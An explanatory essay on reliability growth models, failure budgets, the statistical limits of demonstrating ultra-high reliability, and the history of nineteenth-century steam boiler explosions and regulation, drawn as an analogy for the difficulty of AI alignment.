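# How many accidents maturing technologies needed before they became reliable

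## What a failure budget is and how to calculate one

Reliability growth is the fall in a technology's failure rate as people use it, investigate its failures and correct the faults behind them. Steam boilers, aircraft and medicines all went through this process, and their failures killed people before they became as safe as users now expect. Since the 1960s engineers have had formulas for reliability growth, which they developed mostly on military and aerospace equipment. They can use these formulas to estimate how many failures to expect before a technology reaches a given level of reliability.

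People now ask this question about artificial intelligence because of how developers make it. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, gets its behaviour from a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts to improve the outputs. Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* describes machine learning as searching by trial and error for an algorithm that solves a task, instead of having a person write one. Engineers can therefore produce a working network without fully understanding how it works. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, most of the field has stopped looking for a theory of minds and instead trains very large networks on very large amounts of data.

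Defenders of this method expect it to work for safety as well. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) will probably come the same way. Older technologies are the precedent for this. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a much-discussed scale of how hard alignment might be, running from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs. NP (a famous open problem in mathematics) to "impossible". Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, put the faults that people can detect and train away at the easy end, in what he called the steam engine world. When people can check what a system did, developers can find and correct its mistakes.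 He thought it quite possible that the whole problem is closer to Apollo, because people will not be able to check systems more capable than themselves in this way. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* also objects that the builders of steam engines could survive a mistake and try again.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates that steam engines received some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of safety work over about 200 years, compared with perhaps 3,600 to 27,000 for AI safety so far. A language model produced these rough estimates, so they are weak historical evidence. They also leave out explosions, although inspectors and engineers learned what to fix partly from boilers that had burst. A comparison with AI has to count those explosions too.

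### Failures, exposure and the accepted level

A failure is an event in which a system does harm or stops doing its job. The number of failures depends on which events qualify. A historian of boilers, for example, might count every burst boiler or only those that killed someone. Exposure is the amount of use over which the failures occur, such as person-miles, flights, patients treated or tasks run. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure.

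The best unit of exposure for a failure rate depends on the system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that dangerous failures in aircraft flight control are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. An airline could improve its hourly rate by lengthening its flights, without making any flight safer. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so the natural unit is the demand, meaning an occasion on which the reactor needs the system.

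A technology's failure budget is the number of failures it has, and the harm they do, before its failure rate reaches an accepted level. Someone has to accept that level, whether a regulator, an insurer or the passengers, and a stricter level means a larger budget for the same machine. Civil aviation has one of the strictest. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for large aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a single critical system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

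Accidents can increase even as the failure rate falls. If the rate halves while use triples, there are one and a half times as many accidents a year as before. People living through the change may well believe that the technology is becoming more dangerous, and they would be partly right, because the public as a whole experiences more accidents even though each use is safer.

### The learning loop

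Using a technology does not by itself make it more reliable. If an owner replaces a burst boiler with another of the same design and runs it the same way, the failure rate stays the same. A failure lowers the rate only if people notice it, find its cause, design a fix, spread the fix to the other units in use, and require it of owners who would rather not pay for it. These five steps make up the learning loop.

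Engineers have a standard procedure for noticing failures, finding their causes and fixing them. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US Department of Defense tests its equipment, describes the department's traditional method as "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers run a system until something fails, trace the failure to its root cause, and change the design, or sometimes the manufacturing process or the maintenance procedure. They then run the system again to check that it no longer fails in the same way and that the change has not introduced a new way to fail.

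In a test programme, the developer controls the machines, so the engineers can fix them directly. Once thousands of copies belong to different owners, spreading the fix becomes a separate job, which can take longer than the engineering did. An owner who has never had an accident sees the expense of a safety device more clearly than its benefit, so the loop includes enforcement by law, insurance or some other pressure. A history of inventions is a poor guide to a history of safety because an invention may exist for decades before most of the machines that need it have it.

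Accidents are a harmful way to start the loop. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can reveal the same fault with little damage, provided that someone reports it. An unrecoverable failure is one after which those affected cannot correct the fault and try again. It may reveal a great deal, but nobody can use what it reveals.

### The power-law model

The standard formula for reliability growth began as a pattern in test records. Duane (1964), as the National Research Council recounts, was following the development of fairly complex aircraft accessories. When he plotted the cumulative number of failures against cumulative test time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points tended to fall on a straight line. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to a power law:

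N(T) = kT^b

N(T) is the number of failures up to exposure T. The constant k sets the scale, and depends on the unit of exposure and on how unreliable the system was at the start. The exponent b is the slope of Duane's line. When b equals 1, failures occur at a constant rate and the system isn't improving. When b is below 1, failures become less frequent as use accumulates. When b is above 1, the system is getting worse.

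Crow (1974) turned the pattern into a statistical model in which failures occur at random but their expected number follows the curve. This let engineers put margins of error on their estimates. The US Army's systems analysts popularised the model, and it became the standard in American defence work. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies it to self-driving cars.

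The current failure rate is the slope of the curve at T, which calculus gives as

r(T) = kbT^(b-1)

The average rate over the whole history is N(T)/T, or kT^(b-1), so the current rate is b times the average so far. For example, a technology with b = 0.5 now fails half as often, per unit of use, as it has on average since it began.

NIST, the US standards institute, works through an example in its statistics handbook. A system tested for 1,500 hours failed eight times, after 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. It averaged about one failure every 187 hours, but the failures were spreading out, and the fitted exponent, b, is 0.563. (NIST plots the average time between failures, whose slope is 0.437, or 1 - b.) Multiplying the average failure rate by 0.563 gives a current rate of one failure every 333 hours.

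Littlewood and Strigini offer an explanation for why software failures thin out gradually, and it seems to apply to machines too. A new system contains many faults, some of which cause failures much more often than others. Engineers find and remove those first. If a program has just two faults, one causing a failure every 10 hours on average and the other every 1,000, the first will probably turn up on the first day, and removing it cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold. The second takes weeks to appear. Real systems contain a long tail of these rarer faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

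### Deriving the budget

Suppose that the accepted failure rate is F times lower than the rate today. Under the power law the rate changes in proportion to T^(b-1), so exposure has to grow from T1 to T2 until

(T2/T1)^(1-b) = F

which means that exposure must grow by a factor of F^(1/(1-b)). Cumulative failures grow as the power b of exposure. They therefore grow by

N2/N1 = F^(b/(1-b))

The constant k drops out of this budget formula, so the budget depends only on the size of the improvement and the exponent. The table gives the budget for a tenfold cut in the failure rate and, in the last column, for a hundredfold cut.

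| Exponent b | Growth in exposure for a tenfold cut | Growth in cumulative failures for a tenfold cut | Growth in cumulative failures for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 2,154 times | 215 times | 46,416 times |

Before its accident rate falls to a tenth of its current level, a technology that has already had 100 fatal accidents will have about 170 more if b is 0.3, 900 more if b is 0.5, and about 21,400 more if b is 0.7. Someone with a few years of noisy early records might struggle to tell these cases apart. All three technologies are improving, and when use doubles, cumulative failures rise by 23 percent if b is 0.3, 41 percent if b is 0.5, and 62 percent if b is 0.7.

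The system in NIST's example, with its exponent of 0.563, falls between the second and third rows. To get from one failure every 333 hours to one every 3,330, it would need about 194 times its exposure so far. That is about 291,000 hours, or 33 years of continuous running for a single unit, with about 155 failures in total, compared with eight in the test. A larger fleet would reach that exposure sooner, but under the model it would have just as many failures, because the budget depends on total exposure and not on how quickly it accumulates. This assumes that investigators can find causes and owners can install fixes as fast as the fleet grows. If they can't, engineers learn less from the same exposure and b rises.

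Multiplying the expected number of failures by the average harm per failure gives an estimate of total harm. This works fairly well where failures are similar. Where one rare failure could do more damage than all the others combined, the average from past records is a poor guide to future harm.

### What the curve assumes and what it leaves out

The formula describes a system whose faults people are finding and fixing, and most growth models assume the fixes are perfect. Littlewood and Strigini object that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much a bad repair can add to the failure rate. They cite evidence that the reliability of some large software systems levels off after a long history of corrections, when another fix is as likely to do harm as good. The power law instead predicts that the failure rate will keep falling as long as use continues.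 The National Research Council also describes faults that engineers find but leave in place, often because fixing them would cost too much or is not feasible. These faults limit what testing can achieve unless someone redesigns the system.

The conditions of use have to stay similar as well. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test in the cold, where they fix several faults, and then test in the heat. It may now fail more often, even though it has fewer faults. Gentle laboratory tests also make a system look more reliable than it will be in use. One planning curve in the council's review allows for this difference. The engineers aim for 90 hours between failures at the end of development and expect 81 in operational tests, which they hope will satisfy a requirement of 65. New functions can also lower reliability for a while, when their faults outweigh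 the corrections to the older parts.

These are problems of transfer, or how well lessons from one system or setting apply to a later, larger or more capable one. They matter for AI because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman. If he was right, the failure curve for those models would not simply continue once models became superhuman.

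A good fit does not show what caused the improvement. The formula's only input is exposure, so b combines the effects of everything else that changed as exposure accumulated. If a railway's accidents followed a power law for thirty years, the cause could be better brakes, better-trained drivers, the closure of the most dangerous lines, or a change in which accidents the company reported. The National Research Council notes that the same formula can even describe machines that repairs leave as bad as they were just before they broke. Finding out what worked requires following individual accidents through the learning loop to identify the fault, the fix, how many machines had the fix by what date, and whether that kind of accident then became rarer.

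The model is weakest at forecasting. ReliaWiki's *Duane Model*, an engineers' reference page, acknowledges that no theory gives the model's parameters in advance. They have to come from early data or from similar systems, and early data can mislead badly. Littlewood and Strigini print a record of tests on a command and control system, with periodic estimates of the mean time to the next failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, that estimate rose from 289 units to 1,054, while total running time grew almost twelvefold. A power law relating cumulative failures to running time, with an exponent of about 0.48, fits the two endpoints well enough. But the stretch from the 40th failure to the 80th alone gives an exponent of 0.59, and the stretch from the 80th to the 130th gives 0.38. An engineer who stopped at the 80th failure would have predicted that a tenfold increase in the mean time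 to failure would multiply cumulative failures by 28. The later data give a multiplier of about four.

The National Research Council's review panel accepted growth models for planning tests, and for tracking progress if the models' assumptions hold, but it did not support using them for forecasts without thorough validation. It expected that such validation would regularly show them failing beyond "the very near future". The budget formula is therefore best for working out how many failures an improvement has already taken, and for seeing how much the budget depends on the exponent. A prediction for a new technology needs a range of exponents, which will usually give a very wide range of budgets.

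### Proof by absence of failure

Another way to establish that a failure rate is low is to run the system many times and see no failures. No one has to be hurt in such a test, which requires only enough runs.

Let p be the probability of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1-p)^n. This is the starting point of Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5 percent:

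(1-p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. To claim a rate below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

The confidence figure means only that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, the system stays the same throughout, and the testers would recognise a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim then takes nearly 60 percent more trials. If the engineers fix the fault that caused it, the system is strictly a new one, and the count of failure-free trials starts again from zero.

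Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer with no prior opinion about a program has watched it run for t hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for at least another t hours without one is one half. To have even odds that a program will last a billion hours, the observer would therefore have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours first. By the same calculation, 95 percent assurance about the next hour requires 19 hours without a failure.

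Civil aviation requires reliability on the order of one failure per billion hours. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated the test time for a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A single test unit would take more than a million years on average to fail once. With 10,000 units running side by side, the wait would be 114 years, and they noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

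Even a small failure budget can take too long to use up, because the last faults appear so rarely. Butler and Finelli applied a growth model, which projects how reliability improves as engineers remove faults, to data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bugs. Their model was more generous than the power law, since it assumed that each correction divides the failure rate by a constant factor, about four in this case. On that trend, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs, a tiny failure budget, but at ten inputs a second the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

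Engineers make reliable hardware out of less reliable parts by duplicating the parts, and they can try the same with software by having three teams write the same program separately and letting the machine take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli regard the assumption of independence as the weak point. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program were run on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are hard to handle, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Measuring how often the versions fail together, at the level of reliability that matters, takes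 as long as the original test.

A developer's track record is only limited evidence that its next program will be reliable. Suppose a method of building software has worked in all ten of its previous projects. Starting from no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds after n successes in n attempts at (n+1)/(n+2), which here is 11/12. That leaves a one in twelve chance that the next project falls short, even assuming it is like the others. They argue that a program may well be as good as its makers believe without anyone being able to know it in advance. They quote the airliner software certification guidance of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method gave trustworthy results.

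Neither paper rules out all useful measurement. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, though they doubt that real systems of this kind could be tested so quickly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He concedes that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical everywhere. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommended statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, though its drafters recognised that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high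 reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), about twenty years after first submitting it. They judged its basic message still valid, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect and what they can afford. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the testers could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The second doubt applies directly to testing an AI system on work that people cannot check.

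Some complex products reach extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention the switches of the Bell telephone system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The proof of such reliability comes from the public using very many copies of the product. Littlewood and Strigini write that before that record exists, a society can put the system into service with limited confidence in its safety or keep it out of service. It can also set a less stringent requirement for the first years of operation, but how much risk to accept is then a political decision.

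## Steam boilers: a century of explosions

A boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton ran their steam engines at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made the engines more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. When Watt and Boulton's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson told this story in a paper comparing steam engines with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She pointed out that the danger came from the boiler, which engineers understood much less well than the engine.

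Explosions became common as steam power spread. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* lists 2 recorded explosions of stationary boilers in Britain in the first decade of the century, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s. Deaths in those decades rose from 3 to 209 and then to 710. Bartrip warns that the early figures are almost certainly much too low.

### How a boiler bursts

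Steam pushes outwards on the boiler's shell, which bursts when the iron can no longer take the strain. In a cylindrical boiler the seams that run lengthwise carry the greatest stress:

s = pD/2t

The stress on the seams that run along a boiler is pD/2t, where p is the pressure, D the diameter and t the thickness of the plate. The seams that run around the boiler carry half as much. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the usual boiler on the rivers of the American West as 42 inches across, with quarter-inch walls of wrought iron. At 110 pounds per square inch, the highest working pressure that US law allowed on passenger steamboats from 1852, the stress on its lengthwise seams is 9,240 pounds per square inch. If corrosion eats away half the thickness, the stress doubles, so an old boiler can burst at a pressure it has held for years.

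Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* lists 1,046 explosions between 1800 and 1866, which killed 4,076 people and injured 2,903. Marten, chief engineer to a boiler insurance company in the English Midlands, collected every report he could find because he wanted to base his opinion on facts rather than other people's inferences. He sorted the explosions by cause, though he thought many of the reported causes were wrong.

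| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Too uncertain to classify | 397 |
| Worn-out or corroded plates and rivets | 145 |
| Too much pressure, often from a wedged or overloaded safety valve | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Low water, or scale that kept the water off the plates | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning or fire | 9 |

Each cause accounts for less than a quarter of the 649 explosions he could classify, so no single safety device could have prevented most of them.

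Water cools the iron above the fire, so if the water level drops, or a mineral crust builds up between the water and the plate, the iron overheats and weakens. When the pressure rose too high, the people running the boiler had often caused it. Bartrip writes that it was not unusual for them to put bricks on the safety valve to get more steam. He quotes a factory inspector who doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and who knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

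The shape of a boiler matters because pressure pushes every vessel toward a round shape. The iron in a sphere, or in a cylinder with domed ends, only stretches a little. A flat surface bulges and springs back each time the pressure changes, which bends the joint at its edge back and forth until it cracks. Many early boilers had flat or shallow bottoms. The haystack boilers of Staffordshire, some of them 20 feet across, depended on iron stays to keep the bottom from blowing down into the fire, and Marten knew of makers who had left the stays out of boilers 12 and 15 feet wide.

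Other boilers had the fire inside a wide tube that ran through the water. Pressure on the outside of the tube could make a long one collapse. Strengthening rings around the tube prevented this. Marten describes rows of boilers in which one tube after another collapsed for lack of rings, while the people responsible still believed rings were unnecessary and looked for another cause.

### Why people misread the causes

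An exploding boiler could bring down a factory, and many people could not believe that ordinary steam had done it. Some thought the steam had split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. A jury in Leicester accepted this theory as late as 1866. According to Marten, the real cause in that case seems to have been a manhole that weakened the shell. Others believed that steam standing in a boiler became much hotter than its pressure implied, and that opening a valve then turned the water to steam all at once.

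Marten explained the explosions without any unusual cause. Water under pressure boils at a higher temperature than in the open air, so a working boiler holds a large mass of water that is too hot to stay liquid at normal pressure. When the shell tears, the pressure drops, and much of that water turns to steam and throws the pieces about. Because this violence comes after the boiler has already failed, an investigator had to find the first tear and work out the condition of the boiler just before it. People looking at the wreckage often confused the first tear with the damage that followed.

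Newspaper reports of boiler explosions described the destruction at length but mostly left out the boiler's construction, dimensions and pressure. Until the 1880s, the only official inquiry into an explosion on land in Britain was the coroner's inquest, which took place only if somebody had died. The engineer William Fairbairn told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the juries were not competent to understand explosions, and that most of the witnesses knew even less. The juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, which he thought owners often took "as a licence for a repetition of neglect". Coroners could call an engineer, but, as Bartrip shows, nobody had settled who should pay him.

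Many explosions went unrecorded. Marten thought perhaps no form of boiler had exploded more often than the haystack, but he had no records of the great majority of these explosions. Haystack boilers generally stood in isolated places at collieries, where a burst seldom did enough harm to attract attention. His total of 1,046 may also extend beyond Britain, since it includes 320 marine boilers and he mentions American explosions in the same paper. Bartrip's figures for British stationary boilers up to 1869 add up to 904 explosions and 1,565 deaths.

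### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The first systematic attempt to find the causes took place in Philadelphia. The Franklin Institute, a society that craftsmen and scientists had founded there in 1824 to promote the mechanical arts, offered a silver medal in 1827 for a way of making boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. In February 1830 a boiler burst on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Congress asked Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to report on how to prevent such accidents. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Ingham read about the institute's work in a newspaper and agreed to pay for a list of experiments costing about $1,500. This was the first federal money for private research.

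Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist, supervised the work. His team built a small glass boiler with brass ends, which let them compare the true water level with the gauge reading, and an iron boiler a foot across and three feet long. They used both to test the theories of the day, including one that water sprayed into an overheated boiler would flash into steam and burst it. In their tests the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. They also showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler.

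The team took boilers to an abandoned quarry and showed that raising the pressure slowly could make them explode as violently as a sudden rise would. Many river engineers had believed that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion. The team also examined the alloy plugs that French law required on steamboats, which were supposed to melt and let off steam when a boiler grew too hot. Steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, so the plugs no longer melted at the right temperature. Bache solved the problem by enclosing the alloy in a tube that let heat through but kept the pressure off. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

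The institute sent its report on explosions to Congress in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for safety devices and operators, and penalties. But few of the people who ran boilers on the western rivers heard about the findings. Langlois and colleagues note that the main report appeared in only 500 copies, besides instalments in the institute's journal. In later debates over the law, people were still confused about what caused explosions. In 1849, some thirteen years after the first report, the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the study in a report of his own, which had a print run of 10,000 copies.

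### The western rivers from 1825 to 1860

Langlois and colleagues provide the data needed to measure reliability growth on these rivers. Using a thesis by Denault, a co-author, they estimate the distance travelled each year by passengers and crew, and the explosions and deaths per million person-miles. Multiplying the rates by the distances recovers the original counts, which are whole numbers in every year except 1830. The mileage printed for 1830 repeats that of 1828, which must be a mistake, and the rates printed for 1830 fit about 148.6 million person-miles, 15 explosions and 171 deaths. With that correction, there were 293 explosions and 3,129 deaths in 36 years.

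| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 3.79 | 19.6 |
| 1830–38 | 3,139 | 78 | 906 | 2.48 | 28.9 |
| 1839–48 | 9,907 | 99 | 787 | 1.00 | 7.9 |
| 1849–52 | 6,964 | 52 | 770 | 0.75 | 11.1 |
| 1853–60 | 20,752 | 47 | 578 | 0.23 | 2.8 |

About half of all the travel took place after 1852, with only 16 percent of the explosions. The power-law model can show how unusual those last eight years were. There had been 17 explosions in 449 million person-miles by the end of 1829, and 246 in 20,459 million by the end of 1852. The exponent that joins these two points is

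b = ln(246/17) / ln(20,459/449) = 0.70

Total travel had roughly doubled by the end of 1860, to 41,211 million person-miles. If the same curve had continued, the cumulative number of explosions would have reached

246 × (41,211/20,459)^0.70 = 402

The curve therefore predicts 156 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but there were 47. The prediction depends on the starting point, because 1830 was such a bad year. If the first point includes 1830, b falls to 0.58 and the prediction to 123, still more than two and a half times the actual number.

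With an exponent of 0.70, halving the 1852 rate would have taken ten times as much travel as there had been so far, and about 1,000 more explosions. Instead, the rate fell by more than half within a year, a drop that extending the curve from earlier experience on the rivers would not have predicted.

The measured improvement depends on how exposure is counted. Between 1825–29 and 1856–60, explosions per person-mile fell about 21-fold, but explosions per ton of shipping fell only about eightfold, from 19 a year for every 100,000 tons to 2.5. The two figures differ because each ton of shipping produced 2.7 times as many person-miles by the end of the period. Some of that increase came from fuller boats, which lowered the rate per person-mile without making boilers any safer. But boats also became faster and ran on more days of the year, so each ton came to involve more boiler use, which the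 per-ton rate ignores. The improvement in the boilers themselves was probably between the two figures.

Passengers gained less than either figure suggests. Deaths per person-mile fell only 6.7-fold over the same period, because the average explosion killed 5 people in the late 1820s and 16 in the late 1850s. The data also end five years before the worst accident, in April 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis while loaded far over capacity. Well over 1,000 people died, equivalent to more than a third of all the deaths in the 36 years of data.

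### Did the law make steamboats safer?

In John Burke's standard 1966 history, an unregulated industry failed to control its boilers until public anger and scientific evidence forced the federal government to act. Langlois and colleagues tested this account. They agree that the 1852 act helped, but argue that the industry had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that Congress's first attempt at regulation, in 1838, had no measurable effect.

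Congress passed the 1838 act after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April. The explosion killed 151 people by one count, and more than 180 if *Invention & Technology* is right about the number aboard. The act required every steamboat boiler to be inspected twice a year but set no criteria for the inspections. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also made it easier for victims to sue by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few did, partly because many owners had little money to pay them.

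The 1852 act set up a federal Steamboat Inspection Service with nine supervising inspectors (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). Each year the inspectors had to fill every boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or crack in this test without exploding, because cold water under pressure stores very little energy. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could order repairs at any time. Boats needed an adequate supply of water to the boilers and an extra safety valve in a locked case, where the crew could not tamper with it. The act denied a licence to any passenger steamboat that had not complied, so an owner who ignored the rules could lose his business.

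To separate the effect of the law from the general trend, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributed to a result. They included the passage of time, the average age of the boats, how heavily they were loaded, and a variable marking the years from 1853 onward. With the other factors held constant, the explosion rate was about 65 percent lower after the act, and the death rate about 83 percent lower. A similar variable for 1838 made no significant difference. When they moved the 1853 start date back to 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, which suggests that it wasn't simply part of an earlier improvement.

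They also projected explosion rates from the earlier trend. Multiplying those rates by the actual travel gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, close to the power-law predictions and far above the 47 that occurred. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. If the projection is right, part of the act's effect was to bring forward an improvement that was coming anyway.

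Their paper is a first draft, and it contains some slips besides the 1830 mileage. For a test of whether the trend itself changed after 1851, they report a statistic of 5.31, but their own figures give about 3.9. That is still above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion holds. Their description of the earlier improvement as steady is harder to defend, because the explosion rate fell sharply in 1839 and then stayed at about 1 per 100 million person-miles for ten years. The 1838 act is unlikely to have caused the sudden fall, since its inspections had no standards, although the raw numbers alone might suggest that it did.

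The counts also help explain why contemporaries thought the system was failing. Explosions per person-mile fell by a quarter between 1839–48 and 1849–52, but travel grew so fast that explosions rose from about 10 a year to 13. Deaths rose from 79 a year to 193. Burke and his critics can both find support in this record, because boilers were becoming more reliable while more people died. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought the shock of individual disasters moved legislators more than any calculation of relative risk. By such a calculation, boiler explosions killed people at a rate of the same order as car accidents did for most of the twentieth century.

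Several improvements reached the boats just before the act, which makes it harder to say how much the law contributed. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped for passengers, while the fire kept burning and the water level fell. The "doctor pump", which worked even while the boat stood still, came into wide use in the years before 1852. At about the same time, boilermakers replaced brittle cast-iron ends with wrought iron, and glassmakers learned to make gauge tubes that steam did not cloud. The Franklin Institute's findings began to circulate more widely in 1849.

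Langlois and colleagues suggest that this federal support for research may have done more for safety than the regulations. Their regressions don't measure the effect of research, so this is a conjecture. They also propose that safety improved because boats came to have fewer owners each, and these owners had more reason to supervise their crews. This cannot explain the improvement of the 1830s, because their table shows that the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 percent in 1830 to 32 percent in 1840, before falling to 14 percent in 1860.

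The regressions also cannot show which part of the 1852 act worked, though the pressure tests are suspected. At least one safety device introduced under the act, the Evans safety guard, was controversial, and Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats it as a failure of scientific technology. Comparing passenger boats with freight boats might help, since boats without passengers stayed under the old inspection system for many years. If explosions declined as much on freight boats, better pumps and knowledge would be the more likely cause.

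The best argument for the law is that knowing what caused explosions had not been enough to stop them. The Franklin Institute sent Congress its report in 1836, and between 1837 and 1852 another 177 explosions on the western rivers killed 1,968 people. No one can say how many of those explosions the institute's recommendations would have prevented. But nearly two thirds of the deaths in the whole series came after investigators had found the main causes and proposed remedies, and before Congress required owners to use them.

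### Boilers on land

The 1852 act did not apply to boilers in American factories, mills or locomotives. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that boilers on land outnumbered those on water by hundreds to one and had almost no effective supervision. By then private companies had begun to inspect them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the year after the *Sultana* disaster and, according to Design World, its inspectors set high standards for construction. An insurer has good reason to inspect boilers because it pays when one bursts. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* printed Hartford's count for 1880, when 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, and steamboats and other vessels had 15.

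British manufacturers had started earlier. In 1855 William Fairbairn and 271 steam users set up an association in Manchester to inspect one another's boilers, partly for safety and partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". It charged members 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and its inspectors could only give advice. At first it refused to offer insurance, arguing that insured owners would become careless. Commercial companies that offered both inspection and insurance took its customers, so in 1864 it agreed to pay if a boiler it had inspected exploded.

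Bartrip judges that the private inspection bodies had good safety records, but in 1870 fewer than 20,000 boilers were under independent inspection, out of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000. The owners who signed up were probably the careful ones, so these records are weak evidence that inspection made boilers safer. Inspectors also could not shut down a dangerous boiler. The chairman of one insurance company told Parliament that he could only refuse to renew the policy, and that he knew of boilers that had stayed in use after such a refusal, sometimes with disastrous results.

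Owners who stayed outside risked little. The courts had developed rules that defeated most claims by injured workers, including one that freed an employer from liability if a fellow worker was at fault. A boilermaker told the same parliamentary inquiry that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Between about 1840 and 1869, deaths from stationary boilers grew faster than the horsepower of the engines they supplied. Better reporting explains some of this. Still, the British figures show no sign of the improvement in reliability that occurred on American rivers in the same years, although British owners were gaining experience just as quickly.

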